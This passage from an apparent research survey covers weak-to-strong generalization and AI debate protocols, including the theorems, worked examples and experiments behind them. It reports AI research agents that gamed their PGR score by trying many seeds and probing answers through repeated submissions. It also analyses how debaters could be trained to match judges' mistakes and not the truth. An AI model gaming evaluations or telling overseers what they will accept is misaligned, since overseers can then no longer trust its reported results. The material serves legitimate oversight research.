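Recent methods often give more weight to labels that seem reliable. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) weights each preference label by the confidence of the weak model that produced it. In a test on questions from four online forums, a weak model with half a billion parameters supervised students with 7 billion and 14 billion. Students trained on the weighted labels scored 56.6% on average in comparisons with their starting versions, against 55.8% with unweighted weak labels and 53.9% with human labels. A separate preference model judged these comparisons, so the result may show only that the weak labels matched that model's judgments more closely than the human labels did.

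In 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported a much larger gain from giving the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer, using a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

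One of their methods, with a PGR of 93%, shows that much of the improvement came from what the student already represented internally. Without using labels, the method searches the student's activations for a direction that behaves like a judgment of quality, in that it reverses when the two responses are swapped. The weak labels then determine which end of the direction means "better", and the method trains mostly on examples where the labels and the direction agree. This works if the student already has a clear internal representation of the right answer, which is the strongest form of the assumption behind weak-to-strong generalization.

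The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one with the highest score, and some changed one answer at a time to see from the score which answers were right. The researchers had not anticipated these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

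Tests on other data are therefore more informative than the 97%. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming datasets that the agents had not optimized for, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. A method that had reached 78% improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise, when the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and the company's own preference data. They suspect they did not draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, since they tried only one simple way of asking for its preferences.

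The agents' search also depended on correct labels, which were used to score every attempt. Developers could run such a search on questions with known answers and apply the best-scoring method to questions nobody can judge, but they would have to assume that the student's knowledge is as easy to find on those questions.

### Why a student that fits the labels must correct some of them

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan prove that under two conditions, a student can't fit the weak labels well without correcting some of them. Of the negative reviews that the rule labels, it mislabels a share $\alpha$ as positive. Two reviews are neighbours if, for example, one is a paraphrase of the other.

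The first condition is robustness, which means that the student gives a review and all its neighbours the same answer. The second is expansion, which requires well-labelled reviews to have enough mislabelled neighbours. For any group $U$ that makes up more than a share $q$ of the well-labelled reviews,

$$P(\mathcal N(U) \mid \text{mislabelled}) > c\, P(U \mid \text{well-labelled}),$$

where $\mathcal N(U)$ contains all the neighbours of reviews in $U$. If $c = 0.848$ and $U$ contains 90% of the well-labelled reviews, then its neighbours include more than 76% of the mislabelled ones. The theorem needs this only for groups that the student could end up answering correctly, which is a weaker requirement than expansion for every possible group.

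The proof has four steps.

1. The student agrees with most of the weak labels, so it gets most of the well-labelled reviews right.
2. By expansion, a large share of the mislabelled reviews are neighbours of reviews that it gets right.
3. A robust student gives neighbours the same answer. All these reviews are negative, so the answer is right for the mislabelled neighbours too, and the student contradicts their labels.
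4. These corrections account for part of the student's disagreement with the labels. The rest limits how many well-labelled reviews the student can have got wrong.

To turn this into a bound, let $d$ be the share of labels that the student contradicts, $e$ its true error rate, and $a$ the share of mislabelled reviews that it corrects. With two possible answers,

$$e = d + \alpha - 2\alpha a.$$

The 2 appears because each correction removes one of the supervisor's mistakes and also explains one disagreement that could otherwise have been a new mistake. If the student is robust on every review, expansion implies that $a \ge c'(1-e)$, where $c' = c/(1-\alpha+c\alpha)$. Substituting this gives

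$$e \le \frac{d - \alpha(2c'-1)}{1 - 2c'\alpha}.$$

For the negative reviews, the researchers measured $\alpha = 0.11$, $c = 0.848$ and $d = 0.12$. Then $c' \approx 0.862$, and the student's error rate is at most

$$\frac{0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.725}{1 - 2 \times 0.862 \times 0.11} \approx 0.05.$$

The rule mislabels 110 of 1,000 negative reviews, and the student contradicts 120 of the rule's labels. At least 90 of those contradictions are corrections, so at most 30 are new mistakes. The student also keeps at most 20 of the rule's mistakes, so it makes at most 50 in total, or 5%. Its measured error rate was 4%.

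A robust student could not have copied the rule here. Since $e$ can't be negative, $d$ must be at least 8%, so the student has to contradict at least 8% of the labels. The theorem doesn't require perfect robustness. If the student were inconsistent on a tenth of the reviews, the bound would rise from 5% to about 7%. The theorem also covers students that give most reviews the same answer as most of their neighbours, provided expansion doesn't depend on a few unusual links between reviews.

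For positive reviews, the theory does not guarantee that the student improves on the rule. The rule mislabelled 33% of them, expansion was only 0.497, and the student contradicted 29% of the labels, so the bound on the student's error rate is 37%, higher than the rule's own. The student was in fact slightly worse than the rule, at 35%. It's encouraging that the theory distinguished the two cases, though they are only two classes in one dataset.

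To measure expansion, the researchers needed a well-labelled neighbour for each mislabelled review. They used a language model to paraphrase the review without "horrible" or "incredible", then asked GPT-4 to rewrite one sentence so that it contained the word matching the reviewer's opinion. They trained the student on several samples of reviews and took the lowest expansion they found. The true value could be lower, because nobody can search all groups efficiently. The procedure also requires correct labels to tell which reviews the rule mislabelled. These are easy to get for movie reviews, but researchers cannot check the condition directly on questions that nobody can judge.

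### What disagreement with the supervisor reveals

Could a developer estimate the student's improvement from its disagreement with the supervisor? Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that this works for some tasks in which the answer is a number, such as how well a molecule dissolves. They measure errors by the average squared difference and call the remaining difference between the trained student and the weak labels the misfit. Their theorem is

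$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}.$$

If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

The proof treats the functions that the student could learn as points in a region. The true function lies inside the region, the supervisor's may lie outside, and training picks the point in the region closest to the supervisor's. If the region is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two functions in it, then the lines from the chosen point to the supervisor's function and to the true function meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor's function to the true one is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the chosen point to each. Convexity holds if developers train only the last linear layer of a network, as they often do.

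In experiments with synthetic data and three sets of molecules, the student's gain in accuracy was close to the misfit. When the researchers swapped the roles so that the better model supervised the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss in accuracy. The misfit measures how far apart the two models are, and it is evidence of improvement only under the assumption that the student can represent the truth.

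More disagreement with the labels helps the student in one theorem and weakens the guarantee in the other, because the theorems make different assumptions about where the disagreement comes from. Charikar and colleagues assume that the student can represent the truth and fits the labels as closely as it can, so any remaining disagreement reflects mistakes in the labels that it couldn't represent. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan allow any student, which may also disagree with correct labels.

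In the movie-review task, the student's disagreements with its labels include both corrections and new mistakes, and its gain is the corrections minus the new mistakes, so more disagreement does not always mean more gain. The student contradicted 12% of the labels on negative reviews and reduced the error rate by 7 points. On positive reviews it contradicted 29% and increased the error rate by 2 points. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the misfit result to classification, but its guarantee is for cross-entropy, which scores the probabilities a student assigns. A student can improve on that measure without giving more right answers.

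### Learning a hard pattern from easy cases

Expansion doesn't identify which examples a developer should collect. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) propose a way to choose them in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. They assume that examples can contain an easy pattern, which both models can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. The supervisor is accurate when the easy pattern is present and unreliable when only the hard one is.

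Suppose some reviewers call a film horrible and also mention that they left before the end. The rule labels these reviews correctly because of the word "horrible". The student can learn from these reviews that leaving early goes with a negative label, and then correctly label a bad review that mentions leaving early but never uses the word "horrible". The researchers call the share of examples that contain both patterns the overlap density.

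The researchers tested this on 19 language datasets, with a supervisor of half a billion parameters and a student of 8 billion, and on nine datasets labeled by simple rules. They used an algorithm to estimate which examples contained both patterns, then varied the share of those examples from 0 to 100%. Students generally improved as the share rose, and some came close to the ceiling. Some did worse than their supervisors when there were too few such examples or the algorithm detected them poorly. In simulated data, where the researchers controlled both patterns, most of the improvement was on examples that contained only the hard pattern.

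For human supervision, this suggests looking for cases that people can judge for a simple reason but that also contain the subtle feature the student should learn. For example, a programmer may know that some code is faulty because it crashes, and the student may connect the crash with a memory error that the programmer would have missed. The student can then detect the same error in code that doesn't crash. If a kind of error never has visible consequences, there is no overlap, so people's labels can't teach the student to recognize it.

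### A student that predicts its supervisor

The assumption that a student will not copy its supervisor's errors is least plausible when the student can easily predict what the supervisor will say. Large language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, including its mistakes, so they may represent what a person would conclude as readily as what is true. Christiano, Cotra and Xu raised this problem using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse.

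Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the student could copy the supervisor's answer from the question itself. They added a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 80% to about 5%, with an uncertainty larger than the estimate itself. The confidence loss strengthens the answers a student already leans towards, so it may not help when those answers are its supervisor's mistakes.

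The expansion theorem doesn't rule out a student that learns to predict the rater, since either of the theorem's conditions can fail. Suppose a rater misjudges a medical summary that says a drug doubles a risk, but not one that says the drug raises it from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. A student that predicts the rater will treat the two versions differently, so it is not robust. Developers can detect this without knowing the right answer by checking whether the student's answer changes between versions. They could also collect labels on the clearer versions, which would give the mislabelled summaries more correctly labelled neighbours.

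A rater who misjudges every version is the harder case. The mislabelled summaries then have only mislabelled neighbours, so $c = 0$ and the bound becomes $e \le d + \alpha$. A student that copies all the labels satisfies this bound with an error rate of $\alpha$. It is also perfectly consistent, so comparing its answers to different versions would not reveal its errors. Ruling out this outcome requires fairly strong expansion. With the other figures for the negative reviews unchanged, the bound guarantees an improvement only if $c$ is above about 0.59.

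More encouragingly, larger students in the main experiments agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students, even though training rewarded agreement and larger models have more capacity to imitate. But the researchers warn that their students had no particular reason to be good at predicting small language models, whereas future systems will probably be very good at predicting people.

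### Harder questions than the supervisor can label

If raters label only the questions they understand, the student avoids learning their worst mistakes but must generalize from easy questions to hard ones. Burns and colleagues tested this with correct labels, so that any failure would come from the change in difficulty. They trained models on chess puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300, and tested them on puzzles of all levels. The models did well on average and often improved on puzzles rated 1500 or higher, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they were no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

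On the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well, though including harder examples generally raised accuracy. In preliminary results, training on the examples that GPT-4 rated easiest worked very well. But its ratings may have been too noisy to separate easy questions from hard ones, which would make the task less demanding than it looks.

The movie rule provides a milder test, because it doesn't label reviews in which both words appear equally often. The student never trained on those reviews, but it misjudged only 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan's second theorem covers this case if the unlabelled reviews have both well-labelled and mislabelled neighbours. It limited the error rates to 37% for negative reviews and 33% for positive ones.

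None of this tests how accurate the student remains when it serves as a reward model and another system trains against its judgments. Burns and colleagues list this as an open question, along with how the student performs on more complicated tasks in which it writes an answer instead of choosing one.

### Whether weak models err like people

All the language-model experiments above use a small model in place of a person, which makes them cheap and easy to repeat. The results apply to people only if people's mistakes are about as hard for a strong student to copy as a small model's. Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results may be too optimistic.

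Future models will probably imitate people more easily than today's large models imitate small ones. A small model's mistakes may seem almost random to a larger model, and Burns and colleagues found that random mistakes are the easiest to remove. A common human misconception has a recognizable pattern, and a future model's training data probably contains many examples of it. But the data probably also includes explanations of why the misconception is wrong, which might make the right answer easy to represent too. Existing experiments don't show which influence is stronger.

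The other reason is that the student may have seen good answers during pretraining, since many of the language tasks resemble questions that people have answered online. It won't have seen good answers to problems that no person has solved. The image experiment partly addresses this concern, because the students had learned from images without any labels and still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap. But people recognize objects easily, and those categories may have been unusually natural for the students to learn.

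A closer test would use people as supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models, which would replace a small model's errors with a child's. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes a different test for AI agents that do research. Researchers would train agents on different imperfect measures of success, then test them on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. The correct answers would exist for scoring, but the agents could not have read them. Older models could be tested on more problems, because more results have appeared since their training data ended.

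## Debate in theory: arguments that survive errors in their parts

Weak-to-strong generalization uses whatever labels people can give. Debate is meant to improve those labels by having two AI systems show a judge what the judge would otherwise miss.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, who disagree about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening halfway might pick the wrong place, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. The debate follows only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument, but if both debaters play as well as possible, that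 line is still good evidence, because a debater with a better reply would have used it.

The proposal assumes that in this game lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues present this as an empirical claim, which may hold for only some kinds of question.

### What the proofs assume about people

To see how much a limited judge could achieve, Irving and colleagues replace the person with an algorithm $H$ that has to run in polynomial time, which roughly means that longer questions don't make it impossibly slow. Alice can win if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until $H$ says yes:

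$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1.$$

With perfect debaters, $H$ can go beyond the problems it can solve alone and settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose Alice says there are 25 primes up to 100, 15 of them up to 50 and 10 above. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two parts is wrong. Bob says which one, Alice splits that part again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add a few figures and check whether one number is prime. About thirty splits are enough for the primes up to a billion.

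Now suppose the judge believes that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. If Alice gives the true count of 25, Bob can dispute her figure for 51 to 100, then for 76 to 100, and so on, until after six splits they are arguing about 91. Alice says it isn't prime, the judge disagrees, and Bob wins. If she says 26 and counts 91 as a prime, Bob can't beat her, so training would teach her to say 26.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which defines the right answer as the one that $H$'s judgments lead to. Later proofs define it the same way, using the human judgment oracle. They show that a judge who checks very little can reach the conclusion people would reach if they checked everything, but not that this conclusion is true.

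### Obfuscated arguments

The 2018 theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which part of Alice's argument is wrong. Real systems often won't know this. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither side can locate, although both may know that one exists. The problem had come up in debates that their project ran with people.

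The standard illustration is a number $x$ that is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. Alice claims that $x$ is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says none contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong because the Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But he doesn't know which range contains a factor, and finding one is so hard that a widely used form of encryption relies on that difficulty. He has to guess a range, which Alice then divides into ten again. To reach a factor, he would have to guess right about 300 times in a row. If he guesses wrong once, the debate ends at a number that doesn't divide $x$, and Alice wins.

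The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he insists there must be a flaw somewhere. If $x$ were prime, an honest Alice could make the same argument and a dishonest Bob could raise the same objection.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring Alice to write down every step of her argument in a form that a person could judge. Bob points to a step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find any flaw because he can go through the steps one at a time. In the paper's example, an AI system drafts a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions, and the person reads only the disputed passage.

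The name "doubly-efficient" refers to limits on the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to carry out the argument, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge does much less work, and if people always give the same answer to the same question, the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

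Real people's answers vary, so the paper also covers random answers. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because she estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. Bob objects, and a sample of raters looks at the study. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. This deals with random error but doesn't correct systematic error. If three quarters of raters see a flaw that isn't there, 75% counts as the correct estimate.

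Small inaccuracies in Alice's estimates could also add up over a long argument. If a conclusion holds only when all 1,000 steps succeed, raising each step's chance of failure from 0 to 0.1% lowers the conclusion's chance of holding from 100% to 37%. The paper therefore assumes that changing the probability of every human answer by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the conclusion by at most $K\delta$. For the chain of 1,000 steps, $K$ is 1,000. If the conclusion is the majority of 1,000 judgments, each with a 70% chance of being yes, $K$ is only about 4.

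The number of human judgments grows with $K^2$. With the constants in the paper's protocol, even $K = 1$ would require about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, so the theorem is useful for understanding how that number grows but not for estimating how many judgments a debate would need.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little a judge needs to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation with $m$ steps, and Bob names a step that doesn't follow. The judge reads the number of that step and three of Alice's entries, which takes

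$$\log_2 m + 3$$

bits, or about 23 for a million steps. The paper proves that a logarithmic number of bits is enough for every problem that debate can decide efficiently. The debaters again have unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open how the figure changes if they don't, or if the judge has to consult human values. Reading so little also has a cost when judges make mistakes. The whole verdict depends on one step, chosen by a debater who wants to win, and if the judge is wrong about that step, the verdict is wrong.

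*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that, for hard problems, an argument written out in steps that a person can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when a version that another AI system could judge is short. For a large change to a program, for example, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of code works and answer every plausible criticism in advance. Recursive debate avoids this work because Alice expands only the part under dispute, but it brings back obfuscated arguments.

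### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the recursive splitting but gives Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the false one, and Alice has to show that one of his estimates is inaccurate.

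For the number $x$, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice may bet that this is too low for some range. But she doesn't know where the factor is either, so she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages to zero.

The full protocol works as follows.

1. Alice answers the question with yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small starting reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's probability favours her answer.
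2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. For example, he may say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor.
4. The protocol draws a set of answers from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim. Alice gains on average if his new probabilities disagree with his earlier one in the direction she named, and loses if they disagree in the other direction.
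5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and Bob's probability for it becomes the new one in dispute.
6. They repeat steps 2 to 5, with stakes that rise by a factor of $\rho$ each round. At the end a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice gains or loses the difference between the person's answer and Bob's probability.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. To see why he can't gain by lying, suppose Alice makes a true claim, $\rho = 4$, and there is one round of splitting before the person decides. The starting reward is up to 1/16, the stake at step 4 is 1/4, and the stake on the person's judgment is 1.

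If Bob honestly says 100%, Alice gets 1/16. If he says 20%, he saves 0.8/16 = 0.05. But if he then gives accurate probabilities for the subclaims, they imply that the claim is true, and he loses 0.8/4 = 0.2 for contradicting himself. He could avoid this penalty by also lying about the subclaims, but for the arguments that the protocol allows, at least one of those probabilities must then be wrong by 0.2 or more. Alice chooses that subclaim, the person judges it, and Bob loses at least 0.2. Either way, lying leaves him at least 0.15 worse off.

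### Stability

The step from 0.8 to 0.2 works only if small errors in the subclaims can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. Let $z$ be the correct answers to the subclaims, $z'$ a set of answers that may contain errors, and $M$ the rule that derives the conclusion from the answers. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$,

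$$\Pr[z'_i \neq z_i] \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[M(z') \neq M(z)] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

The condition limits how often each answer is wrong, but the errors may coincide in any way. An earlier version of the paper used conditional probabilities in the definition, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the definition and the theorem.

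The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug show that it works, when two thirds of them do. Suppose eight of twelve studies support the drug. At least two of those eight must be wrong to overturn the majority. If each is wrong 10% of the time, the worst case is that errors always come in pairs. A pair then occurs 40% of the time, so the conclusion is wrong four times as often as any single study, and $\rho = 4$. If the errors were independent, two or more studies would be wrong only 19% of the time.

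A proof with ten steps is much more fragile. If each step is wrong 10% of the time and no two are ever wrong together, there is always exactly one mistake, so the proof always fails and its $\rho$ is 10.

The protocol's two guarantees need different conditions. Completeness means that an honest Alice can win, and it requires her to know the answer to every subclaim and to have a stable argument. She then earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, where $d$ is the number of rounds, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that a dishonest Alice can't do as well, and it requires neither condition. For every Alice there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

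$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. If no stable argument is available, the protocol may reject true claims, but it doesn't reward false ones.

Alice needs only one stable argument, even if her other arguments are fragile. She can argue that $x$ is prime by running the Miller–Rabin test with twelve starting values and claiming that most of the tests pass. A prime passes every time, and an odd composite number fails for at least three quarters of the values. This argument has $\rho = 2$, whereas the argument about ranges of factors fails if a single range contains a factor. When arguing about a change to a program, Alice could similarly offer enough tests that Bob's doubts about any one of them hardly matter.

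The soundness guarantee is weaker in practice than it looks. The paper describes Bob's computing needs as comparable to Alice's, but its bound includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. For twelve subclaims, this factor is about 69 billion. The true requirement may be much lower, and the theory treats $q$ as a small constant. The proof also constructs a good Bob using the correct answers, so it shows that such a Bob exists but not that training would find him. The guarantee applies to Alice's average reward over many questions. Because Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, the paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

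### Letting Bob object to a fragile argument

Li and colleagues give a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob calculates $\rho$ from her answers. If $\rho$ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random and the debate continues on that subclaim. After $d$ rounds, a person judges the last subclaim.

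The table shows how this works when Alice claims that a majority of 99 papers support a conclusion. In the last column, her claim is false, so some of the papers she lists as supportive are not.

| Papers Alice lists as supportive | Papers that must be wrong to overturn the majority | $\rho$ | Chance that a random check finds a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | at least 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
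| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | at least 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |

With a limit of 4, Alice may argue from 66 papers but not from 55 or 50, even if she is right about every paper. A debate about a close vote would need a different argument.

For rules other than a majority, Bob gives each subclaim a weight $t_i$. He makes the sum of the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This smallest sum is the fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of computation, and it equals $\rho$. Bob then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's claim is false, correcting her wrong answers would change the conclusion, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1 and Bob has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking one of them.

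Suppose the conclusion also requires that Alice's search for papers was thorough. That subclaim gets a weight of 1 because reversing it alone would change the conclusion. Each of the 66 supportive papers gets a weight of 1/17. The weights add up to 4.9, so Bob checks the search about a fifth of the time. He needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, so Alice gains nothing from a flaw that neither she nor Bob can find.

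Over $d$ rounds, Bob's chance of catching a false claim is at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho = 4$ and five rounds, this minimum is 1 in 1,024, and at that rate about 3,100 debates give a 95% chance of catching the claim at least once. With 99 subclaims per round, checking every branch would take about 9.5 billion judgments. Unlike prover-estimator debate, the protocol guarantees this minimum chance for each individual question, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

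They also prove that no method can do much better without more knowledge of how people judge. The proof compares two worlds, as in the earlier argument about a rater who is right or wrong 70% of the time. For any method that checks Alice's argument with $m$ human judgments, there is a set of questions at the bottom of the argument that the method rarely checks. Reversing people's answers to those questions gives a second world with the opposite conclusion, but the method would detect the difference with probability at most $m/\rho^d$. To be right 90% of the time in both worlds, it needs at least $0.8\,\rho^d$ judgments, or about 820 for $\rho = 4$ and five rounds.

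This result counts Bob's own predictions of what people would say as judgments, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that a judge may need to read only 23 bits. In that protocol, Bob does all the searching before the judge reads anything. The lower bound also assumes that the questions at the bottom all differ and that human judgment is a black box, so the only way to learn an answer is to ask. For computer programs, mathematicians have found more powerful methods that use the program's code. Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods would carry over to people, though they hope for some other way around the limit.

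How much these protocols can do therefore depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. A long mathematical proof isn't stable, since a single bad step invalidates it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. This would work well if most other subclaims rest on many separate pieces of evidence, but nobody has established that they do.

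### One AI system instead of two

*How to Avoid Debate* questions whether a second debater is necessary. Debate assumes that the two AI systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful, and the paper argues that developers may not be able to rely on either assumption. The paper's alternative requires the conclusion to stay the same if a small share $\varepsilon$ of the human answers changes.

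Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. The paper cites a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showing that no efficient protocol with a single AI system works for every computation that relies on an oracle. If the conclusion depends on every answer being correct, the judge has to check every answer, whereas with two debaters the opponent can point to the wrong one.

In the simplest version of the single-system protocol, the AI system carries out the whole computation and records the answer it claims people would give to each question. It sends the judge a cryptographic fingerprint of this record, so it can't change any entries later, and proves that the recorded answers lead to the claimed conclusion. The judge then picks about $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random and compares them with people's actual answers, which will probably expose a system that misreported more than a fraction $\varepsilon$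 of the answers.

This condition is closely related to stability. If a conclusion survives changes to any 5% of the answers, its $\rho$ is at most about 20, but a low $\rho$ doesn't guarantee that the conclusion survives such changes. In the example with 99 papers and a search that has to be thorough, $\rho$ is only 4.9, yet reversing the answer about the search, one of a hundred, overturns the conclusion. Li and colleagues' protocol checks the search much more often than any one paper, whereas uniform random checks would usually miss an error there. The single-system protocol also needs the whole computation described in advance, so it doesn't help with tasks that people wouldn't know how to carry out even with unlimited time.

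*How to Avoid Debate* suggests that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing each question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works for mistakes that vary between wordings or people, but not for a misconception that everyone shares.

### Mistakes at the point where the debate ends

The theorems about prover-estimator debate apply stability to Bob's probabilities, but the same property also limits how far people's mistakes can spread. Suppose a conclusion needs a majority of twelve subclaims, eight of them are true, and people independently misjudge each one 1% of the time. A majority is seven, so people can get the conclusion wrong only if they misjudge at least two of the eight true subclaims, which happens about 0.3% of the time. If the conclusion is one of twelve subclaims in a larger argument of the same kind, the error rate there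 is lower still, so independent mistakes tend to disappear at higher levels.

If mistakes coincide, stability with $\rho = 4$ allows the error rate to quadruple at each level, so a rate of 1% can grow to 4% after one level, 16% after two and 64% after three. A low $\rho$ therefore protects a deep argument only if human errors are extremely rare or mostly unrelated to each other.

Even scattered mistakes affect what Alice learns to say. Suppose she defends a true claim in 3,100 debates under Li and colleagues' protocol, and people misjudge 1% of the final questions. If she always gives the true answer, she will lose about 31 debates, although a single loss is supposed to show that her claim is false. She can avoid losing by giving the answers people would give, even when they are wrong. In a stable argument with scattered mistakes, this doesn't change the main conclusion, but training rewards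 her for predicting people's judgments rather than for telling the truth.

A shared misconception can make a false conclusion look stable. Suppose only four of twelve studies show that a drug has a worthwhile effect. Four others report that it halves a risk that was already tiny, and people who misunderstand relative risk count these studies as support. Alice claims that eight of the twelve support the drug. Her argument has $\rho = 4$ and passes the check for fragility. Bob picks one of the four misleading studies half the time, but the person who judges it agrees with Alice, so she wins every debate. All the theorems still apply, since people would reach the same conclusion if they judged all twelve studies themselves.

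In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked whether debate could work when the oracle is wrong on some questions. Irving's protocol, designed for an unknown share $\varepsilon$ of wrong answers, is one attempt to make it work. The 2026 paper on prover-estimator debate still lists systematic human error among the problems to solve.

In the original format, Bob could explain to the judge why a halved risk may not matter, and the judge might change their mind. The newer protocols don't give him this option, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that prover-estimator debate lacks this structure of argument and counterargument. But an explanation helps only if the judge accepts it. Irving and colleagues were already concerned about belief bias, the tendency to rate arguments by whether their conclusions fit what one already believes. If both debaters accept a premise that the judge rejects,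 Bob may have no convincing argument left.

Irving and colleagues suggest combining the votes of several judges, giving more weight to better judges, training judges, and finding out which questions people can't judge confidently. They also expect skilled debaters to learn to influence the judge's bias themselves, which would help if reducing a bias is easier than strengthening it, and do harm otherwise.

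## Debate in practice: whether judges are more often persuaded by the truth

Training through debate makes systems more truthful only if a debater defending the truth usually beats an equally skilled one defending a falsehood, and keeps doing so as both become more skilled.

Let $w_s(q)$ be the chance that the judge sides with the true answer to question $q$ when both debaters have skill $s$. Debate relies on the assumption that $w_s(q)$ is above one half and stays there as $s$ grows. Experiments usually report judge accuracy, which is an average over many questions and can hide failures. An accuracy of 84% could mean that the judge sides with the true answer in 90% of debates on nine tenths of the questions and in 30% on the rest. A system that chooses its own side would then learn to give false answers to the remaining tenth.

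### Debates about stories the judge cannot read

To measure judge accuracy, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a reading test about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had verified. General knowledge didn't help the judge because the stories were invented. In 91% of the debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

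The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with language models as the experts. The table shows how often judges were right in the two studies.

| | People debate, people judge | Models debate, people judge | Models debate, models judge |
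|---|---|---|---|
| No expert | about 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 74% | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 84% | 88% | 76% |

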